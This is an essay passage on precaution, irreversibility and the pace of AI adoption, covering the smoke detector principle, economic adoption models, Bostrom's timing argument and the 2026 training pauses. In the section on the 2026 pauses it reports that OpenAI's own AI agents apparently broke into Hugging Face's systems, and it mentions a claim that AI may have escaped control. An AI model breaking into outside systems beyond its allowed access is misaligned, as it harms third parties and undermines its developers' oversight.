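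The crisis of 2007 to 2009 is also a limited test. Many banks failed together and for related reasons, so their failures provide less evidence than the same number of independent failures would. Haldane and Madouros joked that some regulators had since shown "supernatural powers of hindsight", and the same criticism applies to a rule proposed after a crisis because it would have worked in that crisis. Such a rule can miss failures with other causes. The tree would have classified Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, as low-risk, because its assets were about 13 times its capital and its loans were less than half its deposits. The bank failed because rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds and its depositors panicked. Neth and colleagues do say that their thresholds are only an illustration and will not suit every type of bank.

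Banks also change their behavior in response to rules. Because the leverage ratio treats all assets alike, a bank regulated only by this ratio can replace safe loans with risky ones without needing more capital. Neth and colleagues suspect that simple rules are harder to evade because they have fewer exceptions to exploit, but they admit that this is speculation. Basel III, the set of international rules that followed the crisis, combines the leverage ratio with risk-weighted capital requirements. In *Regulatory complexity, uncertainty and systemic risk*, Trapanese welcomes the final version as a step toward simplicity.

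### Simple rules and the worst case

None of this is evidence for maximin. Any rule that ignores the data has no variance, whatever action it requires. Allowing every new technology is as simple a rule as banning every one. Both rules avoid estimation error, and the formula for prediction error doesn't show which is less biased.

Equal division is not a worst-case rule either. Markowitz said he split his own money equally between stocks and bonds because he would feel stupid if the market rose and he had stayed out, or if it fell and he was in. That reasoning is close to minimax regret. Suppose bonds have a fixed return, and stocks will return either 20 points more or 20 points less. If he puts a share s of his money into stocks, his regret is 20(1 − s) if stocks do better and 20s if they do worse, and the larger of the two is smallest when s is one half. Under maximin, he would buy only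 bonds.

DeMiguel and colleagues considered a portfolio rule similar to Gilboa and Schmeidler's, in which the investor takes a set of plausible estimates and prepares for the worst of them. As the investor's dislike of uncertainty grows, this "robust" portfolio moves from Markowitz's toward the one whose returns vary least. They report that this worst-case rule did not outperform dividing the money equally.

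A regulator can, however, build caution into a simple rule. Neth and colleagues point out that a regulator can catch more of the banks that will fail by changing the order of the questions in a tree, or the answers at which it stops, but that this also raises more false alarms about healthy banks. How many false alarms to accept depends on how much worse a missed failure is than a false alarm, not on how simple the tree is.

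The bigger difficulty in extending these rules to AI catastrophe is that researchers could check them against past results. They had decades of monthly returns, and they could compare banks that failed with banks that survived. This is how they learned that the bias of equal division was tolerable. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, there are no such results, so nobody can measure the bias of a rule for preventing it. A leverage limit works like the thresholds at which some AI companies promise to add safeguards, but regulators can check the limit against past bank failures.

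Gigerenzer's argument gives a reason to distrust an elaborate model used to calculate the probability of such a catastrophe from very little data, because slightly different inputs could change the result a great deal. This applies equally whether the calculated danger is negligible or enormous. Sometimes people can test a simple rule on smaller accidents instead, as engineers do when they study near misses, but this helps only if the smaller accidents have the same causes as the catastrophe would.

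## Smoke alarms and choosing without probabilities

A large difference in how bad two mistakes would be can justify preparing for the worst, though simplicity does not. Household smoke alarms often go off when someone burns toast. Johnson and colleagues (2013) explain that engineers make them this sensitive on purpose, because burnt toast and a real fire can produce the same sensor reading, and missing a fire is much worse than a false alarm.

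The American psychiatrist Randolph Nesse thinks natural selection has adjusted coughing, vomiting, panic and other bodily defenses in the same way. He calls this the smoke detector principle. It suggests a defense of reacting to a danger without asking how likely it is, since a good alarm also goes off in many cases where the danger is unlikely.

### How likely a danger has to be

Suppose that responding when there is no danger costs F, and that failing to respond to a real danger costs M more than responding would have. If the probability of danger is p, a person who responds risks an unnecessary cost of (1 − p)F on average, and a person who doesn't respond risks pM. Responding is better when

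p > F / (F + M)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, sounding the alarm makes sense only when the danger is more likely than not. If a miss is nine times as bad, a 10% chance is enough, and if it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 1 in 1,001, or just under 0.1%. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, get the same threshold for someone who always picks the better option, and point out that it falls fastest while the difference between the two mistakes is small. Making a miss nine times as bad lowers the threshold from 50% to 10%, and no further increase can lower it by more than another 10 percentage points.

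In *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, Nesse imagines an impala that hears a noise behind a bush. Running away uses 300 kilocalories, and an attack on an impala that stays put does damage equivalent to 300,000 kilocalories. If running gives complete protection, the impala should run whenever the chance of a predator is above 300/300,000, or 0.1%. The impala uses the 300 kilocalories whether or not there is a predator, so M is 299,700 and the formula gives the same answer. At that threshold, 999 of every 1,000 flights are false alarms. Nesse recalls in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry* that he could not at first believe his own calculations.

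The figure of 999 applies only to noises that just reach the threshold. Louder noises are more likely to come from a lion, so false alarms make up a smaller share of all flights. In another of Nesse's examples, where one cue in ten comes from a real danger, 89% of alarms are false.

An alarm can therefore be wrong most of the time and still have the right setting. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) applies this to medicine. Doctors can often suppress a cough safely, because many coughs do nothing useful, but suppressing coughs too strongly after surgery can lead to pneumonia.

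Few precautions give complete protection. The rule that Nesse contributed to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) compares the burden of a defense with the expected reduction in harm. The impala's threshold would double to 0.2% if running prevented only half the damage, and would rise to 10% if running prevented only 1% of it. The less effective a precaution is, the more likely the danger must be to justify it, even if the danger is terrible.

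### When the exact probability does not matter

An impala that ran from every noise would be ignoring probability altogether. How much it would lose by doing so depends on how well it could tell dangerous noises from harmless ones. Suppose again that one noise in ten means danger, and that running is a loss of 1 and an attack a loss of 1,000. Running every time means a loss of 1 per noise. Nesse assumes that dangerous noises are louder on average, but that the two kinds overlap so much that the best rule still has the impala running from 91% of the harmless ones. The average loss under that rule is about 0.96 per noise, so ignoring loudness adds only 4%.

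Nesse then doubles the gap between the average dangerous noise and the average harmless one. Under the best rule, the impala now runs from about 21% of harmless noises, and its loss is about 0.36. An impala that still ran every time would lose nearly three times as much.

A person also doesn't need an exact probability if every plausible value is on the same side of the threshold. If the threshold is 0.1% and the chance of danger is between 1% and 40%, the person should act, and a better estimate would not change the decision. If the chance is between 0.01% and 1%, a better estimate might change it, because at 0.01%, responding to 10,000 warnings would be about ten times as bad as ignoring them all and suffering one disaster on average. The government in the earlier example was in this position, because its threshold of 4.1% fell inside its range of 1% to 10%.

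So the smoke detector principle still needs probabilities, but a rough judgment that the danger is likelier than the threshold can replace an exact estimate. That judgment is much easier to make when the threshold is very low, but someone who has no idea whether the probability of danger is above or below the threshold can't use the principle.

The threshold should be higher when false alarms are expensive, and the losses from frequent false alarms add up. For this reason, Nesse thinks bans on parking beside fire hydrants may be a mistake. He puts the chance that a fire truck will use a given hydrant on a given day at less than 1 in 100,000. If the parking space is worth $10 a day, the ban is worthwhile only if a blocked hydrant would cause at least $1 million of extra damage. He suggests that communities might be safer if they installed parking meters there and gave the money to the fire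 department, though he did not work out the figures.

The principle also doesn't justify the responses of the participants in the shock experiment. An impala uses the same energy to run whether an attack is unlikely or almost certain, so it can respond in the same way to both. Similarly, people who are offered escape at a fixed price can ignore differences in probability above the threshold where paying becomes worthwhile. But the participants had to name a price themselves, and the most that escape is worth rises in proportion to the probability.

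Many precautions also come in degrees. For a defense of intensity L, such as a fever, Nesse adds its cost to the harm that remains:

total cost = 0.05L + 1/(L + 0.1)

The total is lowest, at about 0.44, when L is about 4.4. It rises to 0.75 when L is three units lower, but only to 0.50 when L is three units higher. A body that can't set the intensity exactly should therefore aim a little high. But Nesse concludes that it is better to aim low when too much of a defense can be catastrophic, as with a very high fever, which can cause seizures.

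### Ignoring probabilities in random gambles

Even when people know the probabilities, rules that ignore them can often find the best option. In 1980 Warren Thorngate, a psychologist at Carleton University, tested heuristics on simulated decisions with two, four or eight options, each with two, four or eight possible outcomes. Most of the heuristics, including some that ignored the probabilities, regularly picked the option with the highest expected value and almost never picked the one with the lowest.

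A small case helps explain why. Suppose there are two options, each with two equally likely outcomes, and a computer picks all four values at random between 0 and 100. Tossing a coin would find the better option half the time, but maximin finds it five times in six. Maximin rejects the option that contains the lowest of the four values. In two-thirds of cases, that option does not contain the highest value, so it has the lower average. In the other third, maximin is right half the time. If one of the two outcomes is almost certain to occur, maximin still finds the better option three times in four.

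A rule that looks only at the best outcome does exactly as well, so this isn't evidence for pessimism. Both rules succeed because, when all the values come from the same limited range, any one of an option's values is a fair guide to its average. But a rare disaster is a poor guide to the average, as with the loss of 1,000 in the government's example when its probability is one in a million. Counting how often a rule finds the best option also treats a slightly worse choice and a ruinous one as equal failures.

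In *The interpretation of uncertainty in ecological rationality*, the psychologists Anastasia Kozyreva and Ralph Hertwig give a different reason for ignoring probabilities. They argue that doing so can be a proper response to uncertainty that nobody can measure. They see uncertainty as a property of the whole system of a person and an environment, not just a gap in the person's knowledge. Like Gigerenzer, they judge a simple rule by how well it suits its environment. Thorngate could test how well rules suited his gambles only because he knew the gambles' probabilities.

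### Snakes and sticks

Some psychologists have extended the argument from bodily defenses to beliefs. Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed error management theory in 2000, and Haselton and Nettle (2006) developed its mathematics in *The Paranoid Optimist*. They argue that if one kind of mistake harmed our ancestors more than another over many generations, natural selection would have favored minds that tend to make the less harmful one.

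Suppose sticks are nine times as common as snakes, and an animal sees something long and thin in the grass. If missing a snake is no worse than running from a stick, the animal should run only when what it sees fits a snake at least nine times better than a stick. If missing a snake is 50 times as bad, it should run even when what it sees fits a stick five times better, which leaves only about a 2% chance of a snake.

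Haselton and Nettle describe several experiments that fit this pattern. People overestimated how often electric shocks accompanied pictures of snakes and spiders, but not pictures of flowers, mushrooms or even damaged electrical outlets. Listeners judged a sound that was getting louder to be closer than an equally distant sound that was getting quieter. Participants preferred sugar from a container labeled "table sugar" to sugar from one labeled "NOT sodium cyanide", although they had watched the experimenter fill both from the same box.

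The theory also predicts overconfidence. Haselton and Buss argued that men overestimate women's sexual interest because missed opportunities left their male ancestors with fewer offspring than wasted courtship did. Haselton and Nettle suggest that people overrate their control over events when trying and failing does little harm. Someone could therefore use the same theory to defend reckless hopes about a new technology, by arguing that a missed benefit was the worse mistake.

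A theory that can explain both fear and confidence may be too flexible. Neth and Gigerenzer (2015), in *Heuristics*, complain that psychologists have used one vague heuristic to explain both why gamblers expect a run of reds at roulette to end and why people expect a basketball player's run of hits to continue. To avoid this problem, researchers who use error management theory need to establish how bad each mistake is without inferring it from the bias. That is difficult, and Haselton and Nettle mostly rate the mistakes in words such as "low" and "high". Nesse reports that he could not find data on how much signals of danger and harmless noise overlap in biological defenses.

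### Caution without exaggeration

McKay and Efferson accept that people should lean toward the less serious mistake, but they point out that expected utility theory already recommends this, and they object that it is a conclusion about how people should act, not about what they should believe. In one of their examples, the actor George Clooney minds a missed romantic opportunity so much more than a slap in the face that he will approach any woman who has at least a 1% chance of being interested. If he knows that 2% of women are, he will approach every woman he meets. He may look deluded because 98% of them will turn him down, even though his beliefs are accurate.

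Overestimating the chance of danger can make a cautious person worse off. Suppose a miss causes a loss of 50 and a false alarm causes a loss of 1, so the threshold for responding to a warning is about a 2% chance of danger. If the true chance is 0.5%, someone with accurate beliefs ignores the warning, for an average loss of 0.25. Someone who overestimates the chance fivefold, at 2.5%, responds, for an average loss of about 1. This person has counted the severity of a miss twice, once in setting the threshold and once in estimating the probability.

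A false belief can be useful if an accurate one is unavailable. McKay and Efferson suggest, for example, that the brain circuits needed for accurate estimates in every situation might take too many resources to maintain. Someone who is bound to misjudge when an approaching object will arrive does better to expect it too early than too late. Knowing the right time and starting to prepare early would be better still.

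It is hard to tell from behavior whether someone has a false belief. A hiker who runs from a stick may overestimate the chance of a snake, or may just think that a bite would be terrible and running takes little effort. In one study that McKay and Efferson discuss, Wilke and Barrett asked people to predict whether the next item in a sequence would be a hit, such as a piece of fruit, or a miss. They paid the same for either kind of correct guess, so neither mistake cost more than the other, and people still guessed as if hits came in streaks. But the sequence was random, so no strategy could do better than another, and even people who knew there were no streaks lost nothing by guessing that way. The experiments with pictures of snakes are stronger evidence of false beliefs, because participants overestimated how often something had happened.

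A government can keep its estimate of a risk separate from its reasons for acting. It can say that a disaster has only a 1% chance and still pay to prevent it, just as AI companies can add safeguards against dangers they consider unlikely. Sunstein's criticism applies to officials who inflate the estimate to win support for a precaution, even when the precaution is worth its cost.

### Old alarms and new dangers

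Natural selection could adjust people's fears only to the dangers their ancestors faced. Haselton and Nettle note that people need less evidence to learn to fear snakes and spiders than to learn to fear guns, cars and electrical outlets, although guns, cars and outlets are much more dangerous today. Nesse describes a similar mismatch in heart failure, when the heart can't pump enough blood and the change in pressure causes the kidneys to retain fluid. Retaining fluid would help if the cause were dehydration, as it usually was in the past, but in heart failure it makes the patient worse.

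Experience can correct some of these settings. People with phobias usually become less afraid after long exposure to the thing they fear, if no harm follows. But Nesse thinks people react to a panic attack as if they had met a real danger, which lowers their threshold and makes another attack more likely.

Neither natural selection nor experience can prepare people for a danger that would kill everyone at once. Fear of snakes could evolve because animals that avoided snakes left more descendants. An extinction leaves no survivors to pass on better instincts. How strongly people fear such a danger is therefore poor evidence of how likely it is.

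## How fast to adopt AI when some steps cannot be undone

An extinction would leave nobody to learn from it, but people might discover that a technology is dangerous before it causes one. If so, the argument from the Hells Canyon dam applies to AI, and it can be worth giving up some benefits now to be able to turn back once there is more evidence. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) used this reasoning in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* to work out how quickly an economy should adopt AI.

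### Why adoption should start slowly

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, each sector of the economy can keep its old technology or switch to AI, which improves faster. There is some chance of a disaster, meaning that AI turns out to have very harmful uses, such as spreading disinformation that damages democracy or disrupting production through cyberattacks. If the disaster happens, every sector that uses AI suffers, and some can't switch back. They give the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to remove language models even after it became clear that students were learning less.

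The longer the disaster fails to arrive, the less likely it is to be coming at all. If μ₀ is the initial probability and λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if there were one, then after t quiet years the probability is

μ = μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀)

Acemoglu and Lensman set μ₀ at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser misuses. They assume that a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, so λ is 0.05. Twenty years without a disaster then lower the probability from 20% to about 8%.

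Let O and N be what a sector would produce this year with the old technology and with AI. If the two start out equally productive, the sector should switch when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is this year's gain from using AI. On the right, μλ is the chance per year that the disaster strikes, and η is the chance that the sector is then stuck with AI. The bracket contains what a stuck sector loses: the output it would have had from the old technology, and the amount by which AI's damage exceeds its output, where δ is the damage as a multiple of output. Both losses continue forever, so the formula converts them to present values using the discount rate ρ and the growth rates of the old technology and AI, g_O and g_N.

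The table applies this formula to their example. The old technology improves by 2% a year, the discount rate is 4%, half of the sectors using AI would be unable to switch back, and the damage varies by sector from one to five times output.

| Quiet years so far | Chance that a disaster is coming | Sectors using AI if it improves by 2.6% a year | Sectors using AI if it improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
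| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |

The sectors with the least to lose switch first, and adoption speeds up as people grow confident that no disaster is coming. Adoption takes a little over 40 years to complete in the slower case and almost 60 in the faster one. The planner in this model doesn't dislike risk or assume the worst, so the argument is the same kind as the one about the valley.

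The decades of delay depend heavily on the assumption that AI starts out no more productive than the old technology, so waiting sacrifices little output. If AI started out 50% more productive, then under the same formula 12% of sectors would switch immediately and all of them would switch within about 29 years in the slower case.

### Why a faster technology can justify more delay

The planner adopts AI more slowly when the technology is more promising, which seems odd. By year 40 of the faster case, AI produces about twice as much as the old technology, but the planner still keeps 70% of sectors from using it.

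This happens because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows with what AI can do. For example, a system that writes more convincingly also writes more convincing disinformation. At a 4% discount rate, a permanent loss that starts at 1 has a present value of about 71 if it grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 if it grows by 3.8%. Being stuck with a harmful technology is therefore about seven times as bad in the faster case. Faster growth also increases the benefits, but most of them then come far in the future, so starting a few years late loses only a small part of the total.

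The result depends on the damage being larger than what AI produces. In sectors where it is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner. The model also gives no result if AI improves faster than the discount rate, because the total value of the future is then infinite. This is a serious gap, since many people who expect AI to transform the economy expect economic growth of much more than 4% a year.

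Extinction fits the model poorly. In the model, a sector that keeps its old technology is safe from the disaster, so slow adoption limits how much of the economy gets stuck. But if AI systems killed everyone, avoiding AI would not protect a sector. Adoption in the model also has no effect on when the disaster arrives, so slowing it never makes a disaster less likely. Someone who wants to slow the development of the most powerful systems needs a further argument, for instance that researchers would use the time to make them safer.

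The case for regulation is more direct. A company that bears only part of the damage will adopt AI too early, and may also adopt it for the wrong uses first. For example, a social media platform could profit from disinformation that is disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on these choices by letting companies use AI freely where the potential damage is low and prohibiting it elsewhere until more time has passed without a disaster.

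### When people learn only by using AI

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not they use AI. The economist Joshua Gans thinks much of the case for delay comes from this assumption. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) compares this "lab learning" with learning by use, where harm shows up only after people adopt the technology.

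Suppose there are two equally important periods. Using AI throughout the economy brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but if AI is harmful, it also does damage of 5. With learning by use, the chance of discovering harm before the second period equals the share of the economy that used AI in the first. With lab learning, tests have a 50% chance of discovering the harm, however much of the economy uses AI. The table shows how much of the economy should adopt AI in the first period.

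| How people learn | Can they stop using AI? | 15% chance that AI is harmful | 22% chance that AI is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | Yes or no | 100% | 0% |
| By use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| By use | No | 71% | 44% |
| In the lab | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In the lab | No | 0% | 0% |

(The figures come from Gans's payoff equations. Two of the solved formulas in the January 2024 draft contain algebraic slips and would give different numbers.)

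At a 22% chance of harm, the expected damage in a period is 1.1 and the benefit is 1, so AI isn't worth using except to learn whether it is harmful. If people can stop later, they should try it everywhere, because they can keep using it if it turns out to be harmless. If they can't stop, they should still try it in 44% of the economy, because waiting would teach them nothing and leave them with the same unattractive gamble in the second period. If they can learn from lab tests instead, they should wait for the results. Permanence reduces adoption in the first period whether people learn from use or from lab tests, but it justifies a complete halt only when tests can replace experience.

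Gans thinks tests work well for products such as drugs and buildings, which behave much the same after approval as before, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A short trial in schools might show that AI makes students harder to assess and less motivated, but miss the benefits of personal tutoring that appear over several years. A new social media algorithm could look harmless in a trial but change people's behavior once everyone used it. Some opponents of a pause in AI development similarly argue that safety researchers had few capable general-purpose systems to experiment on before large language models existed.

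Learning by use is much less attractive when the harm is a catastrophe. In the example, people who can stop should try AI as long as the chance of harm is below one in three. If the damage were 1,000 instead of 5, the limit would be about 0.2%. Even that limit holds only if people survive the first period and can then stop. So Gans's argument is strong for the harms he mostly has in mind (job losses, misinformation and bad tutoring) but weak for a danger whose first clear sign would be the catastrophe itself.

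### Liability instead of a ban

Gans (2024) also doubts that governments should ban a technology once they discover harm. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* compares four policies for a hypothetical technology with two competing versions: banning research on the harmful version, banning its use, taxing its use, and making those responsible pay for the harm afterwards.

Suppose the harmful version is worth 10 today, would be worth 20 after another advance, and does damage of 15 either way. People shouldn't use it now, because the net loss would be 5, but after the advance there would be a net gain of 5. A ban on using it removes the reason to work on that advance. A tax of 15 also keeps people from using the current version, but it leaves researchers a reason to improve it. Banning only the research is the worst of the three policies, because companies can keep using the current version,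 which does more harm than good.

In Gans's model, liability does at least as well as a tax because nobody has yet established the dangers of the second version. Gans assumes that a government can tax only harm it already knows about. Companies that expect to pay for any harm they cause will also consider the unknown dangers.

This reasoning applies only to a limited range of harms. If the damage were 25, adopting even the improved version would be a mistake, and Gans accepts that the case for a ban becomes stronger. The reasoning also depends on the damage staying at 15 as the technology improves. If damage grew in proportion to what the technology could do, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume, the improved version would be worth 20 and do 30 in damage, so improving it would make the loss bigger.

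Liability is also limited in Gans's model because a company can't pay more than it has. The threat of a lawsuit has less effect once the possible damage exceeds the company's resources, and the threat of being sued for human extinction has none, because nobody would be left to sue. Liability can still discourage smaller accidents with the same causes.

### Which step cannot be undone?

So far, the irreversible step we have considered is adopting AI, and some forms of adoption are permanent. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but once it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), it can't recall the copies. *stop ai now*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests without evidence that a dangerous AI may already have escaped human control. Its more plausible concern is that as AI spreads, no single person or institution may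 be able to stop it.

A technology can also become hard to replace while people still control it. Gans describes how nuclear engineers could choose between two main types of reactor after the Second World War. Heavy-water reactors were at first cheaper to run and probably safer, but the developers of nuclear submarines chose light-water reactors, and private companies built on that work. The other designs fell behind, so switching later would have been expensive.

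But delay also does permanent harm, and people who worry about that often cite nuclear power too. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI, Winter and Bullock say that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that cheaper nuclear power could have prevented, and they blame regulation for the high price. If AI could speed up medical research, some of the people who die during a pause would otherwise have lived.

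Nick Bostrom takes this argument furthest in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will die without some great advance in medicine. If people have 40 years left on average and a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400, building it would raise their life expectancy unless it had more than a 97% chance of killing them.

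They may still have reason to wait, because the risk may fall. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% today. During a year's delay, roughly 0.75% of the population dies before superintelligence arrives. With the same life expectancies, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about half a percentage point. Safety research could easily achieve that if it is making good progress, but if it has stalled, people would die during the delay without any reduction in risk.

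Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from living, while a delay of a few years would take very little from them. Someone who gives future people even modest weight should therefore accept a much longer delay for the same reduction in risk. The 1,400-year figure is also speculative, and a smaller gain would justify less risk.

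Under many of the assumptions he tried, Bostrom concluded that the best plan was to develop the system quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. That timing makes sense if researchers can learn the most about a system's dangers by studying the system itself. It also requires that they can study it safely and that its owners are willing to pause just when it has become most valuable. Bostrom warned that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

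### Waiting to legislate

Laws can also be hard to undo. Rinehart (2025) applies the option argument to regulators in *The Value of Waiting*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets. In finance, a real option is the right, without the obligation, to make an investment later. Rinehart argues that a government that hasn't yet passed an AI law holds such an option. It can wait to see which problems appear and then write a better law. If it passes a law hastily, it may give up that flexibility for little benefit.

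Rinehart adds that AI would still be governed during the wait, because the US federal government already has more than 500 relevant regulations, standards and other documents, as well as consumer protection powers and the courts. He concedes that keeping the option open has a drawback, because companies dislike the uncertainty and often lobby for clear rules.

The value of the option depends on how reversible both the law and the harm are. Suppose a law would reduce benefits by 10 a year for ten years. There is a 10% chance that AI poses a danger that, without the law, would do 500 in damage in the first year. After that year, everyone will know whether the danger is real.

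| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Pass the law now, with no way to repeal it | 100 |
| Pass the law now and repeal it if the danger isn't real | 19 |
| Wait a year and pass the law only if the danger is real | 59 |

Legislators should pass the law now if they can repeal it later, but Rinehart is right that they should wait if they can't. If the damage were 5,000, the loss from waiting would be 509, so even a permanent law would be better. Legislators who worry about being unable to repeal a law can write an expiry date into it, which preserves much of the flexibility that Rinehart values, but the release of a dangerous model can't be made to expire.

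His answer to people who fear extinction is that detecting such a danger matters more than preventing it. That could be true of a danger that grows slowly and visibly, but detecting a danger is useless if there is no time left to act or if nobody has the power to act.

Winter and Bullock agree with Rinehart that governments shouldn't regulate AI heavily yet, but want them to prepare while they wait. Their proposals include requiring AI companies to report on their most advanced systems, protecting employees who reveal dangers, sharing information between allied governments, and writing legal definitions that officials can update quickly. In terms of the valley, these measures make it more likely that good information reaches the planner while the planner can still choose. The case for preparing also weakens Rinehart's argument that waiting is valuable by itself, because a regulator that collects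 no information and employs no experts may know little more in five years than it does today.

They reject strict precaution partly because authoritarian countries would continue the research, and partly because they see no reason to treat AI's possible harms as infinite and its possible benefits as finite. AI might, for example, prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic. In preferring light regulation, they also assume from the record of earlier technologies that the benefits will probably outweigh the risks. That record is a reasonable starting point for judging an ordinary invention, but it is weak evidence about one that could cause extinction.

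Winter and Bullock think governments should spend an almost unlimited amount on this preparation, because even a 5% chance of some positive effect would justify the expense many times over. This goes too far, because a 5% chance of a tiny improvement may be worth very little, and as Martin and Pindyck showed, a society that spends without limit on one danger has less left for the others. But the measures Winter and Bullock list would be cheap compared with either a long pause or a catastrophe, so the case for them doesn't depend on their stronger claim about spending.

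### Will people learn in time?

All of these plans rely on news arriving before the irreversible step. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, expressed the opposite view in the title of his October 2026 essay for TIME, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*. If that is true, quasi-option value is zero, as it was for the planner whose news about the valley came after the second decision.

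If news about the risks would arrive too late to act on, people would have one less reason to wait. That wouldn't by itself justify going ahead, because they also couldn't count on correcting their mistakes later, which is the main reason for thinking it safe to proceed. They would have to decide now, using whatever they can say about the size and probability of the gains and losses.

Acemoglu and Lensman are optimistic on this point, since every year without a disaster is evidence of safety in their model. But if the danger appears only in systems above some level of ability that nobody has reached, twenty years without a disaster would leave the probability at 20% instead of lowering it to 8%, because the weaker systems could never have caused one. The first years after someone passed that level would be informative, but the disaster might happen during them.

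Winter and Bullock add that reactions are likely to come late because people handle exponential growth badly. For more than a decade, the International Energy Agency predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or decline, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year. They note that expecting a boom to continue can also do harm, and that optimistic extrapolation from Japan's growth in the 1980s contributed to its later stagnation. Regulators who wait until a trend is beyond dispute may have very little time left to act, though they will often be wrong if they act on every steep curve.

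The outlook is better if dangerous systems cause smaller accidents first. As with modified crops, evidence about the early steps toward a disaster can be much more informative than the number of years without one. But such warnings, and tests of each new model, only help if someone stops when the results are bad. *stop ai now* doubts that the heads of AI companies could do so at the critical moment, and notes that they have said they would like to slow down if they could. This statement is weak evidence that they can't, since it is also a convenient excuse.

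### The pauses of 2026

Events in 2026 provided a limited test. In July, OpenAI found that a large group of its own AI agents had probably broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until August 28. Anthropic, another leading developer, reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

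In September OpenAI again paused training its latest models after further incidents. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

These pauses show that a company can stop some of its most important work and restart it within weeks, even under heavy competition. This is evidence against the claim that stopping is already impossible, and against the fear that any interruption would do lasting damage to progress. The pauses also fit Gans's account of learning, since the companies learned about these dangers by running the systems, and the harm was small enough to recover from.

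However, the pauses came after the incidents, so they don't show that anyone would stop before a first accident that was too large to survive. Pausing training also does nothing about models already released. A few weeks is too short for engineers to find other jobs, for investors to leave or for a law to gain defenders, so restarting was much easier than it would be after a halt of several years.

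Nuclear power is a more discouraging precedent for a long halt. Gans notes that safety concerns stopped the construction of new plants after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. American regulators did not approve construction of another reactor until 2012, although high costs and weak demand for electricity also contributed to the gap.

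## The call to prohibit superintelligence

The companies that paused work in 2026 did so voluntarily and could restart when they liked. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, began a campaign for a much stronger measure. Its Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

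*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists early signatories from across politics and science, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Steve Bannon. Daron Acemoglu, whose model supports adopting AI gradually, also signed, as did Frank Wilczek, who had told the public in 1999 not to worry about black holes at Brookhaven.

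### Who has to prove what

The Statement would require developers to show that superintelligence is safe, whereas a government that wants to ban something usually has to show that it is dangerous. Serious disagreement among scientists would keep the prohibition in force. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, told FLI that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

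Drug companies must also show that a medicine is safe before they can sell it, but regulators let them make it and test it on volunteers first. The Statement covers development itself, so scientists would have to agree about the safety of a system that nobody could legally build, using theory and experiments on weaker systems. The physicists at Brookhaven also had to judge their collider before it started, but they could point to billions of years of cosmic ray collisions, and superintelligence has no comparable natural record.

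The scope of the prohibition is also unclear. Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. In the text that accompanies the Statement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the threshold is "essentially all" cognitive tasks. A system that surpassed everyone at mathematics, programming and writing but couldn't run a business might count under the first definition and not the second.

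Alongside the Statement, FLI released a poll in which 64% of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but that figure seems to include everyone who didn't choose the status quo, even people with no opinion.

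Support for slowing AI development differs from support for prohibiting it. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favor slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, a figure that combines the two positions. The international relations scholar Yossi Mekelberg, for example, takes a 10% chance of extinction very seriously but wants development to slow down rather than stop.

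Gardiner would allow maximin in this case only if nobody can estimate the odds reliably, the threat is realistic, the gains people give up matter little to them, and the cautious choice has an acceptable worst outcome.

### Can anyone estimate the odds?

AI Impacts, a research group, invited nearly 20,000 researchers who had recently published AI papers to take a survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier.

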